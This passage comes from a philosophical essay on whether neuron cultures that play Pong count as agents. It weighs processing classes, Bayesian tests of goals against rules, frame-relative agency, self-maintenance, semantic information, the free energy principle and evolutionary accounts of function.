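The factor α may change over time, but not because of the input. Apart from the noise, anyone who knows α can work out the input from the response. An elaborate chain of levers and rolling balls also counts as a device, because one could trace its steps backwards.

**Class II** systems transform the input in a way that can't simply be undone, and they can retain traces of earlier input:

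R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

The transformation T itself stays fixed.

**Class III** systems have a transformation that changes with their own output:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)

Here G is the rule by which each response alters the next transformation. The system may treat the same input differently the second time because of what it did the first time. Kagan and colleagues claim that every agent must belong to Class III, but not that everything in Class III is an agent.

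Very simple circuits belong to Class III. For example, an automatic volume control might multiply its input by 3 and lower this factor by 10% whenever the output exceeds 5. Given a steady input of 2, it produces outputs of 6, 5.4 and 4.86, after which the factor stays the same. The output has changed the transformation, so the circuit satisfies both equations.

Kagan and colleagues give an example of their own. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has received. They place an ordinary memristor in Class II and then add slow adjustments to its input:

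V(t) = A(t) u(t) + b(t)

db/dt = γ (η* − η̄)

The signal u passes through an adjustable gain A and offset b to give the voltage V. The memristor's average recent state is η̄, and the designer chooses the target η*. When the average falls below the target, the offset rises, and a similar equation adjusts the gain. In a simulation, these adjustments were enough to move the memristor into Class III. Kagan and colleagues say that the device does not learn.

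A deeper difficulty is that the line between Classes II and III depends on what we count as internal state. We can describe the volume control's factor as part of its state. The output is then the state times the input, and the state falls by 10% whenever the output exceeds 5. This rule never changes, so the same circuit now belongs to Class II. Kagan and colleagues use this reasoning to keep the ordinary memristor in Class II, since its resistance varies but the law governing the variation is fixed. The laws governing the adaptive memristor are fixed too. Kagan and colleagues could reply that the adaptive memristor's gain and offset change much more slowly than the rest of the device, so they should count as part of the transformation. That convention is reasonable, but it requires a threshold for how much slower the change must be.

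Thermostats appear under two classes for a similar reason. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers often use both names for a controller that switches a heater fully on or fully off. Many such controllers have two thresholds. If the heater comes on below 19 degrees and goes off above 21, then at 20 degrees it may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. These controllers fit Class II because they have this simple memory. Even a thermostat with one threshold doesn't fit Class I well, because you can't tell from the heater being on whether the room is at 12 degrees or 18.

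The simulated thermostat is in Class I because its switching follows a regular wave that is independent of the input, like a heater on a timer, so it isn't really controlling anything. A thermostat that recorded how far it had overshot and switched off earlier the next time would satisfy the equations for Class III.

If the volume control belongs to Class III, neural cultures almost certainly do too, because they are plastic. Kagan and colleagues place biological neural networks there on the basis of existing models, without having tested a culture. In their simulations, a drifting relation between input and output indicates adaptation, but a culture's responses could also drift because the dish is drying out. An experimenter could send the same test pulses before and after a period of normal firing, then repeat the procedure with a culture in which a drug blocks firing during that period.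 Only a change that required the firing would show that the culture's own output had altered its input-output transformation.

Passing would not bring the culture much closer to agency, since an automatic volume control would pass too. The requirement may also exclude too much. An organism that fed and repaired itself by fixed rules with some memory would be in Class II, yet it could meet all three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for an agent. Kagan and colleagues don't commit to one definition of agency, so they cannot derive the requirement from one.

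### A goal or a rule

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting behaviour. We take the physical stance when we predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, the design stance when we rely on what it was built to do, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and predict its behaviour from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. We can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat by saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" it is colder. Dennett held that this stance is appropriate where it is useful.

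*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but its apparent desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is a far shorter description.

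They turn the comparison into a calculation. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an "agent" chooses whatever best serves a goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many possible goals or many possible rules. An explanation therefore scores poorly if it needs a long list of possibilities and only one of them fits.

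Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device followed a rule that set its direction based on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

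| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, with probability 0.92 |

For the object that went straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the agent explanation is e^6.85, or about 940, times as likely. For the random moves, both explanations are poor, and the device explanation is only slightly better. An object can therefore have a high probability of being a device even if no one has found the device's rule.

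For one further path, the result depended on whether the agent could change its goal. The object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation scored 64.49 and an agent with a single goal scored 92.14, so the object looked like a device, since lower scores are better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal along the way, its score fell to 30.30, and the object looked like an agent.

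### Scoring a paddle

Applying this method to a culture reveals a problem with simple tasks. Imagine six balls, three above the paddle and three below. The paddle goes the right way five times and makes one mistake, going up when the ball is below. With two possible ball positions and two possible moves, there are only four fixed rules. If a device follows its rule 90% of the time, the probabilities of these six moves are:

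| Rule | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards the ball | 0.9⁵ × 0.1 | 0.059049 |
| Move away from the ball | 0.1⁵ × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Always go up | 0.9⁴ × 0.1² | 0.006561 |
| Always go down | 0.9² × 0.1⁴ | 0.000081 |

With equal weights, the device explanation has an average probability of 0.0164. Now suppose an agent might want to meet the ball or to avoid it, and also acts accordingly 90% of the time. These goals predict the same moves as the first two rules, and their average probability is 0.0295. The probability that the paddle belongs to an agent is then 0.0295 / (0.0295 + 0.0164), or 64%. But if we add two more possible goals, staying at the top and staying at the bottom, the agent explanation also averages 0.0164, and the probability falls to 50% even though the paddle's behaviour is the same.

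Kenton and colleagues generalise this criticism. When a system has few possible behaviours, a goal can't describe them more briefly than a rule. They add that the method uses only what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock happens to be good at blocking water.

Reversing the paddle would help with both problems. Suppose the culture adapts and again sends the paddle the right way on five balls out of six. The old rule linking ball signals to firing would give this result a probability of only 0.000009, because it would predict the opposite firing. The goal of meeting the ball would give it a probability of 0.059049, which is 6,561 times as high. The goal would have less of an advantage over a device with a built-in rule for relearning, so the result wouldn't exclude every mechanical explanation.

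In the most general version of the method, the possible devices include every computer program, and some programs work out how to pursue a goal. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, though the description is somewhat longer, and this limits how strongly the evidence can favour agency. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. They note that this might make everything look like an agent if the agent explanation is not penalised for the time planning takes, so they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate.

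The three tests classify the comparison cases differently. For cases not covered in the works that proposed the tests, the entries below apply those works' definitions.

| Case | Adapts if its actions have other effects? | Processing class | Does a goal explain its behaviour better than a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | I, or II if its earlier motion counts as memory | no |
| Thermostat | no, but yes with its designers | I or II | about equally well |
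| Bacterium | probably not, but yes with its evolution | III if its sensitivity adjusts | about equally well for swimming to food |
| One neuron | unknown | III | unclear |
| Culture | unknown | probably III | too close to call in simple games |
| Animal | yes | III | usually |
| Trained program | not after training ends, but yes with its training | II if its settings are fixed | yes, if it is skilled at a complicated task |

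AlphaGo's network is the clearest example of the disagreement. It looks like an agent when we compare explanations of its play, but not when we ask whether it would adapt if its actions had different consequences. The results can differ because a policy that no longer changes can still produce skilled behaviour.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

All three tests require someone to make choices in advance. The result of the causal test depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of Pong includes the paddle's position but not the spikes that move it, the test may label that position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on these choices. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, the intentional stance is optional and one system can usually be seen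 as an agent in many ways.

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that every one of the four conditions of agency depends on a reference frame.

- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing with it, the stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the action seems to come from the ball and its operator, not the wall. But whether a causal model contains an agent depends on its variables, and someone has to choose them.
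- **Goals.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have exactly that as its goal, and a rock might aim to convince everyone that it is a rock. If a system gives every outcome a value of zero, all actions are equally good, and whatever it does is a perfect pursuit of its goal.
- **Adaptation.** A program that turns left at a red light and right at a green one changes its output with its input, so we could call it adaptive. We could also say that it follows one fixed rule and never adapts. The volume control allowed the same two descriptions.

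Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame, and a proof, to later work.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system, and therefore not objective. The objection has some force because Abel and colleagues call the choices "arbitrary". But a property can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone who measures carefully in the same frame will get the same speed. The processing classes also depend on a frame, because the line between Class II and Class III depends on which variables we count as part of the transformation.

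The number of agents in a frame can depend on how much detail it includes, but some frames are still wrong. A common kind of learning program has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues show that a detailed diagram of this program contains two agents and a coarser diagram contains one, and that both are accurate. A diagram in which only the critic is an agent is a mistake, because it wrongly implies that the program has no incentive to influence its reward.

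Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, also treat agency as relative but open to empirical test. They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. An ant can be an agent at one scale and an anthill at another, but we have to observe systems to find out which ones meet the definition. Even a definite answer is not always useful. They accept that an electron could in principle qualify, if its position and spin allowed it to categorise its surroundings.

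The comparison with speed has limits, though. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency. Their frames also include decisions about which goals and changes are meaningful, while choosing the track as a frame requires no such judgment about motion. An observer who wanted to deny that the Pong culture is an agent could count only a skill that lasts until the next day as adaptation, and one who wanted the opposite answer could count any change in firing.

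Abel and colleagues suggest limiting this freedom by choosing frames according to how well they predict or explain. The paddle example shows how this could work. A culture that gave every outcome a value of zero would have no reason to prefer either direction, so each of its six moves would have a probability of one half, and the whole sequence a probability of 0.0156. If the culture's goal is to meet the ball, the sequence has a probability of 0.0590, nearly four times as high. The goal therefore explains the moves better than indifference does, even though indifference is compatible with any moves the culture might make.

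Testing how well each of two goals predicts a system's behavior can't always show which one it has. In the original Pong set-up, hitting the ball also gave the cells regular pulses instead of random ones. A culture trying to hit the ball would therefore make the same moves as one trying to keep its input predictable, so ordinary play couldn't show which goal the culture had, if either.

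## Whose goals cultured neurons serve

Swapping the feedback in the Pong experiment would help show whether a culture was trying to return the ball or to keep its input predictable. After a hit, the cells would receive random pulses and the ball would restart in a random direction. After a miss, they would receive regular pulses and the ball would bounce back into play. A culture that aimed to return the ball should keep returning it, while one that avoided unpredictable input should learn to miss.

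Neither result would show that the goal was the culture's own. Behaviour can show which state a system tends to reach, but a marble reliably reaches the bottom of a bowl even though nothing is at stake for it. Kagan and colleagues sometimes write as if they accept this, putting "desirable" and "undesirable" in quotation marks when they describe hits and misses, and calling what their system displays "externally defined goal-directed behavior".

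Barandiaran and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas. An artefact is a single thing because people treat it as one, whereas an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Goals can also be loaned, as when a thermostat's target temperature belongs to the householder. The thermostat loses nothing if the room stays cold.

### How self-maintenance could create norms

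The best-known account of how a system could own its goals grew out of the theory of autopoiesis. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word in the early 1970s from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes, and that forms a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

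Maturana and Varela thought biologists could describe living systems completely without mentioning purposes, so they didn't intend autopoiesis, or self-production, as a theory of goals. Later writers, Varela among them, argued that a system that must keep producing itself has something at stake. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis alone isn't enough to explain this, because a system either produces itself or has stopped doing so. For things to go better or worse for a system while it is alive, it must also detect that it is approaching the limits of survival and change course. He called this capacity adaptivity.

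Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed the idea in *Biological Autonomy* (2015) under the name organisational closure. Their basic unit is a constraint, which is anything that shapes a process without being used up during it. A riverbank constrains the flow of water, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction. Constraints wear out over longer periods, so something has to replace them. A system has closure when its constraints depend on one another for their production and repair. On this account, a part has a function if it helps maintain the organisation that maintains the part, and it malfunctions when it fails to do so.

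A candle flame's heat melts the wax and draws in air, so in a sense the flame sustains the conditions of its own existence. But it doesn't make the wick or the candle, and it has no set of parts that repair each other, so Moreno and Mossio deny that it has closure.

Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that goals take the place in agents that equilibria have in ordinary physics. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at equilibrium and stays there without doing anything, but a bacterium has to keep working to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings, because at equilibrium it would be dead.

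### What a neuron does for itself

A neuron has much of this organisation. The pump that moves sodium out of the cell also keeps the cell from taking in too much water and bursting. An intact membrane holds in the machinery that makes proteins, including new pumps. A spike takes about a millisecond and leaves the pumps and channels intact, but they wear out over hours or days and the cell replaces them.

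Neurons also regulate their own firing. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues used a drug to block inhibition in cultures of rat cortical neurons. Firing rates shot up, but over the next two days the cells weakened their excitatory connections and the rates returned almost to normal. When the researchers blocked firing instead, the connections grew stronger. Prolonged overactivity lets in enough calcium to kill a neuron, so keeping its firing within a safe range helps it survive. That gives a neuron a better claim to having a goal than a controller with an arbitrary target has.

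But neurons are less independent than *E. coli*, which can build everything it needs from sugar and a few salts. Neurons also need signals from other cells. For some of their human cultures, Kagan and colleagues added BDNF, a growth factor that helps neurons survive, along with antibiotics and a coating for the cells to stick to. They mixed in one supporting cell for every four neurons and used a drug to stop the supporting cells from multiplying.

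Of these supplies, sugar is raw material, which every living thing takes from outside, but a growth factor works more like an instruction, because the cell may destroy itself without it. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) hold that a claim of closure is weaker when an experimenter or a host persistently supplies one of the constraints. By that standard, a cultured neuron is largely but not completely closed.

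The culture as a whole has a weaker claim to goals of its own. Its cells support one another, but the layer has no membrane of its own and relies on people to regulate its surroundings. Playing well doesn't help it survive either, because the technicians change the medium on a schedule that doesn't depend on the score. If goals come only from self-maintenance, returning the ball is the experimenters' goal.

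### Patients, cows and sheepdogs

This reasoning may seem to lead to false conclusions in other cases. A patient on a ventilator can't breathe without a machine, and a dairy cow eats what the farmer provides, but nobody thinks the patient's goals belong to the hospital or the cow's to the farmer.

Dependence alone can't disqualify the culture, then. The patient's body still heals wounds, fights infections and regulates its temperature, and these activities keep the patient alive whoever supplies the oxygen. The cow walks to the trough and avoids the electric fence. The neurons likewise use the supplied nutrients to build membranes and pumps for themselves. The trouble with Pong is that moving the paddle, unlike healing a wound, makes no difference to whether the system survives.

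A working animal can serve a person's goal by pursuing its own. A sheepdog moves the flock to where the shepherd wants it, but may do so for food, for praise or because it enjoys the chase. Perhaps the Pong feedback works in the same way. Strong random pulses might push the neurons' firing out of its safe range, and the cells might then adjust their connections until the pulses became less frequent.

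The timing counts against this explanation, because Turrigiano's cells took two days to restore their firing rates, while the Pong cultures improved within minutes. Neurons have faster ways of changing their connections, but it is less clear that these help the cell survive. If they don't, the experimenters used a mechanism in the neurons rather than a goal the neurons had.

### How much the ball matters to survival

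Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to measure whether the information a system has about its surroundings matters for its survival. They begin with a viability function V, which measures how far the system still exists at some later time. They then compare what actually happens with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlations between the system and its environment:

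ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

For example, swapping rocks between fields would scramble the correlations between the rocks and their surroundings. After a year, the rocks would have crumbled no more than if they had stayed in place, so ΔV is close to zero. It is also close to zero for hurricanes over an hour, if each one is moved to another stretch of warm ocean. But a bird that remembers where it hid its food is more likely to starve if moved to an unfamiliar forest, so its memories have a high value.

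For V they use the negative of the system's entropy, a measure of how widely its possible states are spread:

V = Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a system spread over many arrangements is probably dead. They also mention another option, the probability that the system is in one of its viable states, which is easier to calculate with.

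Suppose sugar is equally likely to be on a bacterium's left or right, and the ball is equally likely to be above or below a culture's paddle. The numbers below are invented.

| | Bacterium | Pong culture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the response fits the situation | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chance of survival if it fits | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Chance of survival if it doesn't | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Viability with the correlation intact | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 | 0.99 |
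| Viability when scrambled (the response fits half the time) | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ΔV | 0.28 | 0 |

The bacterium's response carries about 0.53 bits of information about the sugar, and the culture's firing carries about 0.03 bits about the ball. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count only the smallest amount of information needed to keep viability at its actual level as meaningful. By this measure, all of the bacterium's information is meaningful and none of the culture's is. Usually only part of the information is meaningful. In their own simulation, a creature in the middle of a row of five squares has the 2.32 bits needed to identify which square holds its food. It can eat from its own square or either neighbouring one without moving, so it doesn't need to tell those three apart, and only 1.37 bits are meaningful.

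An engineer could make the ball matter to the neurons' survival by connecting the nutrient pump to the score. If a miss lowered the chance of survival to 0.80, ΔV would rise to about 0.02. But a thermostat would also have a positive ΔV if its battery recharged only when the room was at the right temperature. A positive value shows that a correlation helps a system to last, but not that the system produces and repairs itself, or that it acts because of that benefit.

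A value of zero also doesn't show that a goal isn't the system's own. A person's survival doesn't depend on Pong either, so by this measure the position of the ball would be meaningless to a human player, yet some people want to win. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that survival is a minimal component of nearly all goals, since an agent usually has to exist to achieve anything else. Their argument leaves room for other goals. So anyone who denies that the culture has a goal must also explain where the human player's goal comes from and why the culture lacks that source.

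### Whether a firing pattern can keep itself going

Habits may be one such source. A person who smokes or plays chess strengthens the habit by acting on it, even if the habit does nothing for the body. Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency allows for such habits.

A firing pattern in the Pong culture might also sustain itself if, as Kagan and colleagues suggest, the regular pulses stabilise the connections that produced a hit. Returning the ball would then keep the pattern going, and a miss would threaten it. This is the best argument that something in the dish has its own goal of returning the ball, although the goal would belong to the pattern of activity and not to the cells or the layer.

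The case is still incomplete. The pattern depends on the experimenters' software to link a hit to the change in the connections. No one has shown that the pattern changes what the culture does when its own persistence is threatened. Whatever formed also seems not to have lasted into the next session.

### Avoiding unpredictable input

Kagan and colleagues based their feedback on Friston's free energy principle, according to which any system that persists apart from its surroundings behaves as though it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. If o is the input that the system receives and s its hidden cause,

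F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log₂ p(o)

Here p is the system's model of how causes produce inputs, and q is its current estimate of the cause. D measures how far that estimate is from the best one the model allows. The last term, −log₂ p(o), is the "surprise", which is large when the model gives the input a low probability. Because D is never negative, F is always at least as large as the surprise. Neither the model nor the estimate has to be conscious, since connection strengths and firing rates could encode them.

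Suppose a ball is equally likely to be high or low, and a certain electrode pulses with probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.1 when it is low. Under the model, the overall probability of a pulse is one half, so when the electrode pulses, the surprise is 1 bit. If the network still treats high and low as equally likely, D is 0.74 bits and F is 1.74 bits. If it raises its estimate of the probability of high to 90%, D falls to zero and F to 1 bit.

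Perception can lower F no further than this. To lower it further, the network must act to bring about input it expects. Friston calls the combination of perception and action active inference. Kagan and colleagues concluded from it that if unpredictable stimulation follows every miss, a network should change its activity in ways that make misses rarer.

The better scores with feedback fit this prediction. The team also looked for evidence in the neurons' responses. They couldn't measure free energy directly, so they used the entropy of the responses as a stand-in for average surprise. Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses that followed a miss. At rest, when the cells received no such pulses, it didn't change.

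The rise is weak evidence, because random pulses would probably make firing more varied whether or not the network was minimising anything. When the experimenters replaced the pulses with four seconds of silence, entropy adjusted for the number of spikes rose even more. If the cultures were avoiding high entropy in their own activity, they should have improved at least as much with silence as with random pulses, but they improved less.

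Kagan and colleagues answer that the entropy of the neurons' activity need not match the entropy of their input. Silence is predictable, but afterwards the ball sets off in a random direction, so a miss still leads to more uncertainty than a hit. They describe their results as supportive but "not conclusive". Their answer is reasonable, but it means they can no longer use the entropy of the neurons' activity to tell what the cultures avoid, and must rely on their own description of the stimulation.

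The difficulty returns if we treat the firing as the system and, following Kolchinsky and Wolpert, define its viability as negative entropy. Returning the ball avoids the random pulses that raise entropy, so information about the ball now has a positive value. But a dead culture never fires, so its activity has the lowest possible entropy and therefore the highest viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity. They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, and their method gives an exact answer only after that choice.

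### Isomura's tests

Takuya Isomura, Kiyoshi Kotani and Yasuhiko Jimbo tested the principle more directly, though without a game, in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation According to the Free-Energy Principle* (2015). They stimulated rat neurons through 32 electrodes, with pulses controlled by two hidden signals. Half the electrodes followed the first signal three times out of four and the second signal otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. Separating such mixtures is like following one voice at a noisy party. With training, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first signal and others mainly to the second, although the cells never received either signal unmixed.

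In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani, Jimbo and Friston made the test quantitative. They fitted a model to the early part of training and used it to predict how the connections would change later. They also gave some cultures drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable. Both kinds of drug disrupted the separation, much as changing the model's initial assumptions about the hidden signals would disrupt the model.

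These experiments are better evidence about learning than the entropy measurements are, because the model had to predict changes that hadn't yet happened. But the neurons' responses had no effect on the pulses. The cultures could improve their estimates of the input but could not act to make it more predictable, so the experiments didn't test the half of the theory that concerns goals.

A model's good fit to a culture also doesn't show that the culture has goals. Isomura, Hideaki Shimazaki and Friston showed in 2022 that a broad class of neural networks, including simulated ones, behaves exactly as if it were minimising free energy under some set of assumptions. It is therefore unsurprising that some set fits a particular culture, though which assumptions fit may be informative.

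### Pendulums and candles

López-Díaz and Gershenson make this criticism of the whole principle. They note that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit the kind of probabilistic description that the principle's supporters apply to organisms. They argue that such a description can't by itself show which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints.

Some defenders accept part of this criticism. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues allow that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam perform a trivial kind of active inference as they fall into step. They reserve autonomy for systems that can model the future and so choose between actions by their expected results. Friston and others have also replied by comparing the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. They regard it as a mathematical starting point, not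 a hypothesis about which things are agents. No single experiment could refute it, they argue, although experiments can refute the particular models people build with it.

A third reply brings the principle closer to self-maintenance. As López-Díaz and Gershenson report, Julian Kiverstein and colleagues proposed in 2022 that each process inside an organism has its own statistical boundary, and that the organism is autonomous when these processes keep one another within viable limits. López-Díaz and Gershenson think this is promising if researchers first establish which processes maintain each other.

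All three replies make the principle easier to defend but less useful for deciding whose goal the culture serves. If pendulums also conform to the principle, a culture can conform to it without having any goals. Some further condition, such as foresight or self-maintenance, is then needed to distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't.

An older objection is that organisms should sit in a dark, silent room if they only want to avoid surprise. Friston and others answered that evolution and experience lead an animal to expect food, light and company, so it would find the room very surprising. A cultured neuron has spent its life in something like that room. Its genes may have prepared it for constant signals from a body, but it has experienced very little input. We can't say what input it should seek without knowing whether its genes or its experience shapes its model.

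### Functions from evolutionary history

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and other philosophers think that the norms of living things come from the past. They hold that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but their function is to pump blood because only that effect helps to explain why animals have hearts. The same approach explains what signals mean. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recount the example of a frog that flicks out its tongue at any small black spot. Selection favoured this response because such spots were usually flies, so the spot signifies a fly to the frog.

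On this account, a neuron has the functions of a part because, as Potter and Mitchell argue, its machinery evolved because of what it did for animals. A heart in a jar still has the function of pumping, and a neuron in a dish likewise still has the function of passing on signals for an animal that isn't there. If it fails to fire, it is defective, even though no animal is worse off. On the self-maintenance account, the neuron in the dish doesn't have that function, because a part has a function only while it contributes to a system that maintains it.

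Neither evolution nor the cell's needs gave the neurons the task of returning a ball. But Justin Garson, who defends a version of the historical account, argues that selection can also create functions within a lifetime when parts compete to persist, as connections do in a developing brain. If some connections in a Pong culture outlasted others because they helped to return the ball, then on Garson's theory, returning the ball could be their function.

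Even so, the goal might not be the culture's own. Breeders selected greyhounds for speed, which gives their long legs a function in racing, but it was the breeders who wanted to win races. Likewise, the experimenters decided which firing patterns would bring the culture regular pulses.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject the historical approach for their own purposes. They object that it applies only to things that have undergone natural selection, which leaves out protocells and synthetic organisms, and that it makes meaning depend on a system's past instead of on how it works now. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment illustrates the second objection. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of a living person. The copy's heart pumps, but under the historical approach pumping isn't its function, because it has no evolutionary history.

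Millikan accepts this conclusion because, she says, her theory concerns real organisms and not accidental copies. The human cells in the Pong experiment raise a less fanciful puzzle. They came from stem cell lines that originated in the foreskin of newborn boys, and they were never part of a brain. Their genes still have a long history of building brains, so a historical theorist can say that the cells have the functions of neurons. But those functions come from the ancestors' brains, and we can't infer from them what is good for the cells now.

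### Separating autonomy, goals and agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson think much of the confusion comes from using one word for several conditions. They distinguish four, and the last column applies them to the Pong culture.

| Condition | What it requires | Pong culture |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | the system regenerates the constraints it depends on, using matter and energy from outside | largely true of each cell, partly true of the layer |
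| Goal-directedness | the system's organisation steers it towards states that keep it viable | true of cells that regulate their firing, not shown for play |
| Agency | the system produces and maintains its own anticipation of possible futures, and this changes how it deals with its surroundings | not shown |
| Open-endedness | the system can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success | not shown, since the experimenters fix all three in the game |

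Not every system follows this order. A machine can pursue a target without maintaining itself, and a virus can reproduce without being autonomous, because it relies on its host's machinery. Under their definition of agency, which is stricter than the one Barandiaran and colleagues gave in 2009, a system that only returns to a safe state after a disturbance is goal-directed, but it is an agent only if it acts in anticipation of future events.

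They propose several measurements, all of them still preliminary. One of these, measurement–control complementarity, concerns the link between sensing and acting:

MCC = ½ [I(S now; A later) + I(A now; S later)]

S is what the system senses, A is what it does, and I is the information that one carries about the other, given the system's internal state and viability. The second term is zero for the organoids that responded to Braille letters, because their spikes didn't affect later stimulation. Both terms can be positive in Pong, but they can also be positive in an ordinary control system, so López-Díaz and Gershenson don't treat a high value as sufficient.

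Another measure, the semantic closure index, gives the proportion of a system's "interpreters" that the system itself maintains. An interpreter is whatever turns a signal into a consequence, and each is weighted by how much it matters for the system's viability. In Pong, the software determines how the spikes affect the paddle and how the ball affects the cells, and people maintain that software. The index is undefined for the game unless the game affects the culture's survival, because otherwise every interpreter has a weight of zero and the calculation divides zero by zero.

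Anticipation is easier to test. In a video description, Kagan and colleagues note that the paddle often moves to the ball's eventual position before the ball has even reached the back wall. This could be foresight, but a paddle that tends to drift in one direction would sometimes do the same. López-Díaz and Gershenson would require two findings. First, adding the culture's internal activity to a statistical model should improve predictions beyond what current and past stimulation allow. Second, disrupting that activity should impair the culture's handling of new situations more than a disruption that does the cells equal harm but leaves the relevant activity intact.

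López-Díaz and Gershenson's account of nervous systems helps to explain why the culture is a difficult case. They treat spikes as something like symbols, discrete events in a medium of continuously changing voltages. A spike has meaning only in an organisation that can read it and that maintains whatever reads it. In an animal, other neurons and muscles read the spikes, and the body that they move keeps them all alive. In the Pong culture, other neurons still read the spikes, but the software that turns spikes into paddle movements would work just as well if the cells died. López-Díaz and Gershenson think a cell, a tissue and a nervous system may each need a different description of how its parts sustain the whole, and they don't expect to find neural agency at one privileged level.

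## How parts combine into a larger agent

If neural agency has no privileged level, as López-Díaz and Gershenson suspect, a neuron, a layer of neurons and an animal might all be agents at once. It is also possible that only the animal is. People on both sides of this question call neurons the building blocks of agency, because the phrase can mean either small agents that combine into a larger one, as people form a committee, or parts that help to produce agency without having it themselves, as bricks help to make a house.

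Unless even atoms are agents, some agents must consist of parts that are not agents. A bacterium, for example, consists of molecules, and a water molecule has no goals. A part can also be an agent whose aims are unrelated to what it contributes, like a horse that turns a millstone. A neuron would be such a part if it regulated its firing for its own good while the animal used it only to pass on signals.

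### Why neither the animal nor the cell settles the matter

It is a fallacy of division to conclude that a part has a property because the whole has it, and a fallacy of composition to conclude that a whole has a property because its parts do. With agency, every combination occurs:

| | The whole is an agent | The whole is not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The parts are agents | a committee carrying out a policy | people waiting at a bus stop |
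| The parts are not agents | a bacterium and its molecules | a rock and its minerals |

Whether a layer of a mouse's neurons is an agent depends on how its cells coordinate. We can't infer that it is one from the fact that the mouse is an agent, or even from proof that each neuron is. The neurons might be like people at a bus stop, who each have a destination but do nothing together.

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that some groups of people meet all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, although only the members are alive. If she is right, the lack of a surrounding membrane doesn't rule out a culture of neurons as an agent. But the groups she describes coordinate and create shared norms, which nobody has shown a culture of neurons to do.

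Some definitions of agency exclude tissue from the start. One reason Okasha gives for talking about agency is that it seems to belong to organisms and not to the levels above or below them. In *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency* (2024), Moss objects that this risks circularity. If agency means whatever is special about organisms, a cell culture is excluded by definition, and we learn nothing about the culture by saying it isn't an agent.

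### Levin's nested agents

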